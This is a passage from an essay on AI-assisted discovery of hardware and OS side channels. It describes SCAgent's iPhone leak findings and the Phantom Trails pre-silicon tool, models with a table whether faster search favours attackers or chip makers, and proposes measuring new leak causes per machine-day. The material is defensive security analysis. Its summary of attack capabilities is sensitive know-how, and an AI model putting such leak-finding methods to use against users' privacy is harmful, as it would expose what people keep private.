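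*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) describes SCAgent, a system that uses AI to search for new side channels on iPhones. Its agents look for events that a user might want to keep private, and a language model proposes measurements that could reveal them. A separate step checks whether each measurement works. SCAgent found 39 previously unreported kinds of measurement across 24 system interfaces that ordinary apps can use. Without using any channel known from earlier iPhone research, it identified the app on screen with 95.0% accuracy and websites with 90.1%. The researchers reported their findings to Apple in January 2026.

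These leaks are in the operating system, so Apple can remove or blur the measurements with an update. They are weak evidence of how well a model would find weaknesses in a processor, because an operating system has named interfaces that a model can read about and try one by one, whereas the relevant parts of a processor are mostly undocumented. A model's success at finding errors in software is weak evidence about hardware for the same reason, since the model can often read the source code and see the program crash. A chipmaker could reduce this difference by giving a model the design files.

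### Whether cheaper search helps attackers or defenders

*Phantom Trails* (2025) describes a tool that uses access to a processor's design to find leaks before manufacture, when designers can still change the circuit. On BOOM, an open-source core, the tool reliably detected every Spectre and Meltdown variant known on that core within 24 hours, without templates for the attacks. It also found a new variant, which the researchers reported to BOOM's maintainers. The model checker that exposed the flaw in MOAT, the Rowhammer defence, can likewise help memory makers find flaws while they can still change the design.

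But designers benefit only if they search enough. Suppose a new chip has 20 leaks, and finding any particular one takes 100 machine-days on average. The maker searches for 10 machine-days before the chip goes on sale and repairs whatever turns up. Attackers then search for 50. If each leak is equally easy to find at any time, the maker leaves 20 × e^(−0.1), or about 18, and attackers find 39% of those. Now let search become faster for both sides:

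| Speed of search | Leaks left when the chip goes on sale | Leaks that attackers then find |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 18.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 times as fast | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 times as fast | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 50 times as fast | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Faster search helps attackers at first and defenders later. The maker could avoid the period when it helps attackers by searching longer. At five times the present speed, 100 machine-days of search would leave about 0.1 leaks instead of 12. But a simulated processor runs far more slowly than a real one, so a machine-day before manufacture covers fewer tests, and faster search could help attackers for longer than the table suggests.

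Chips already on sale don't get this benefit. If the maker had left 18 leaks in an older chip, attackers searching 50 times as fast would find nearly all of them. The maker could find them too, but its fixes would reach many machines late or not at all. When AMD announced the divider leak, it was still working with Linux's developers to add the fix to Linux.

The calculation also assumes that both sides can recognise all 20 leaks. More computing time won't reveal a leak that the test can't detect, just as Fuzzilicon can't detect traces in the cache. The divider leak went undetected for years until someone thought of filling unknown buffers with a victim's data and looking for a second value. A far more capable attacker might invent many such tests, which worries me more than the same attacker running today's tests faster.

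An AI attacker could do the reverse engineering that people now do by hand, and design better ways to separate a signal from noise. But it would still have to run every test on a chip, and it could not use a channel that doesn't exist, exceed a channel's capacity, or carry out an attack that needs physical access without having that access. Automated search is therefore most dangerous where a strong leak exists and nobody has looked for it properly.

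### New causes per machine-day

A count of discoveries can't distinguish leakier chips from better search, so researchers should count how many new causes they find for a given amount of searching. The published figures show how hard this is to do fairly:

| Search | Effort | New results | Machine-days per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleksenko and colleagues | 88 machine-days | 4 leaks across isolation boundaries | 22 |
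| *TREVEX* | 21 machine-days | 1 leak, in AMD's divider | 21 |
| Tol and colleagues | 47 days of data | 8 ways to start transient execution | 6 |

The agent seems the most productive, but its results are the furthest from a usable attack. Counting all four findings that SecWest lists for TREVEX would lower TREVEX's figure to about 5. Oleksenko and colleagues could make up to 4,500 measurements per second, while TREVEX averaged about 1,600 runs per second.

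A fair comparison would run the same tools, with the same number of tests, on several successive chips from each manufacturer. Whenever a better tool appeared, researchers would run it on the old chips as well. If it found three new causes on a 2020 chip and three on a 2026 chip, the tool would have improved and the chips would have stayed about as leaky. If it found three on the old chip and none on the new one, that would suggest the designers were making progress, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need to agree on a list of known causes beforehand, as in the test of whether repairs converge.

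A long search that finds nothing is also informative. If a tool found no new cause in 300 machine-days on a chip, the true rate for leaks that the tool can recognise would probably be below one per 100 machine-days. If the rate kept falling from one chip generation to the next, even as researchers added new kinds of test, that would favour the closability claim. The inexhaustibility claim would be more plausible if each new kind of test found as many causes on the latest chips as the previous kind had on older ones.
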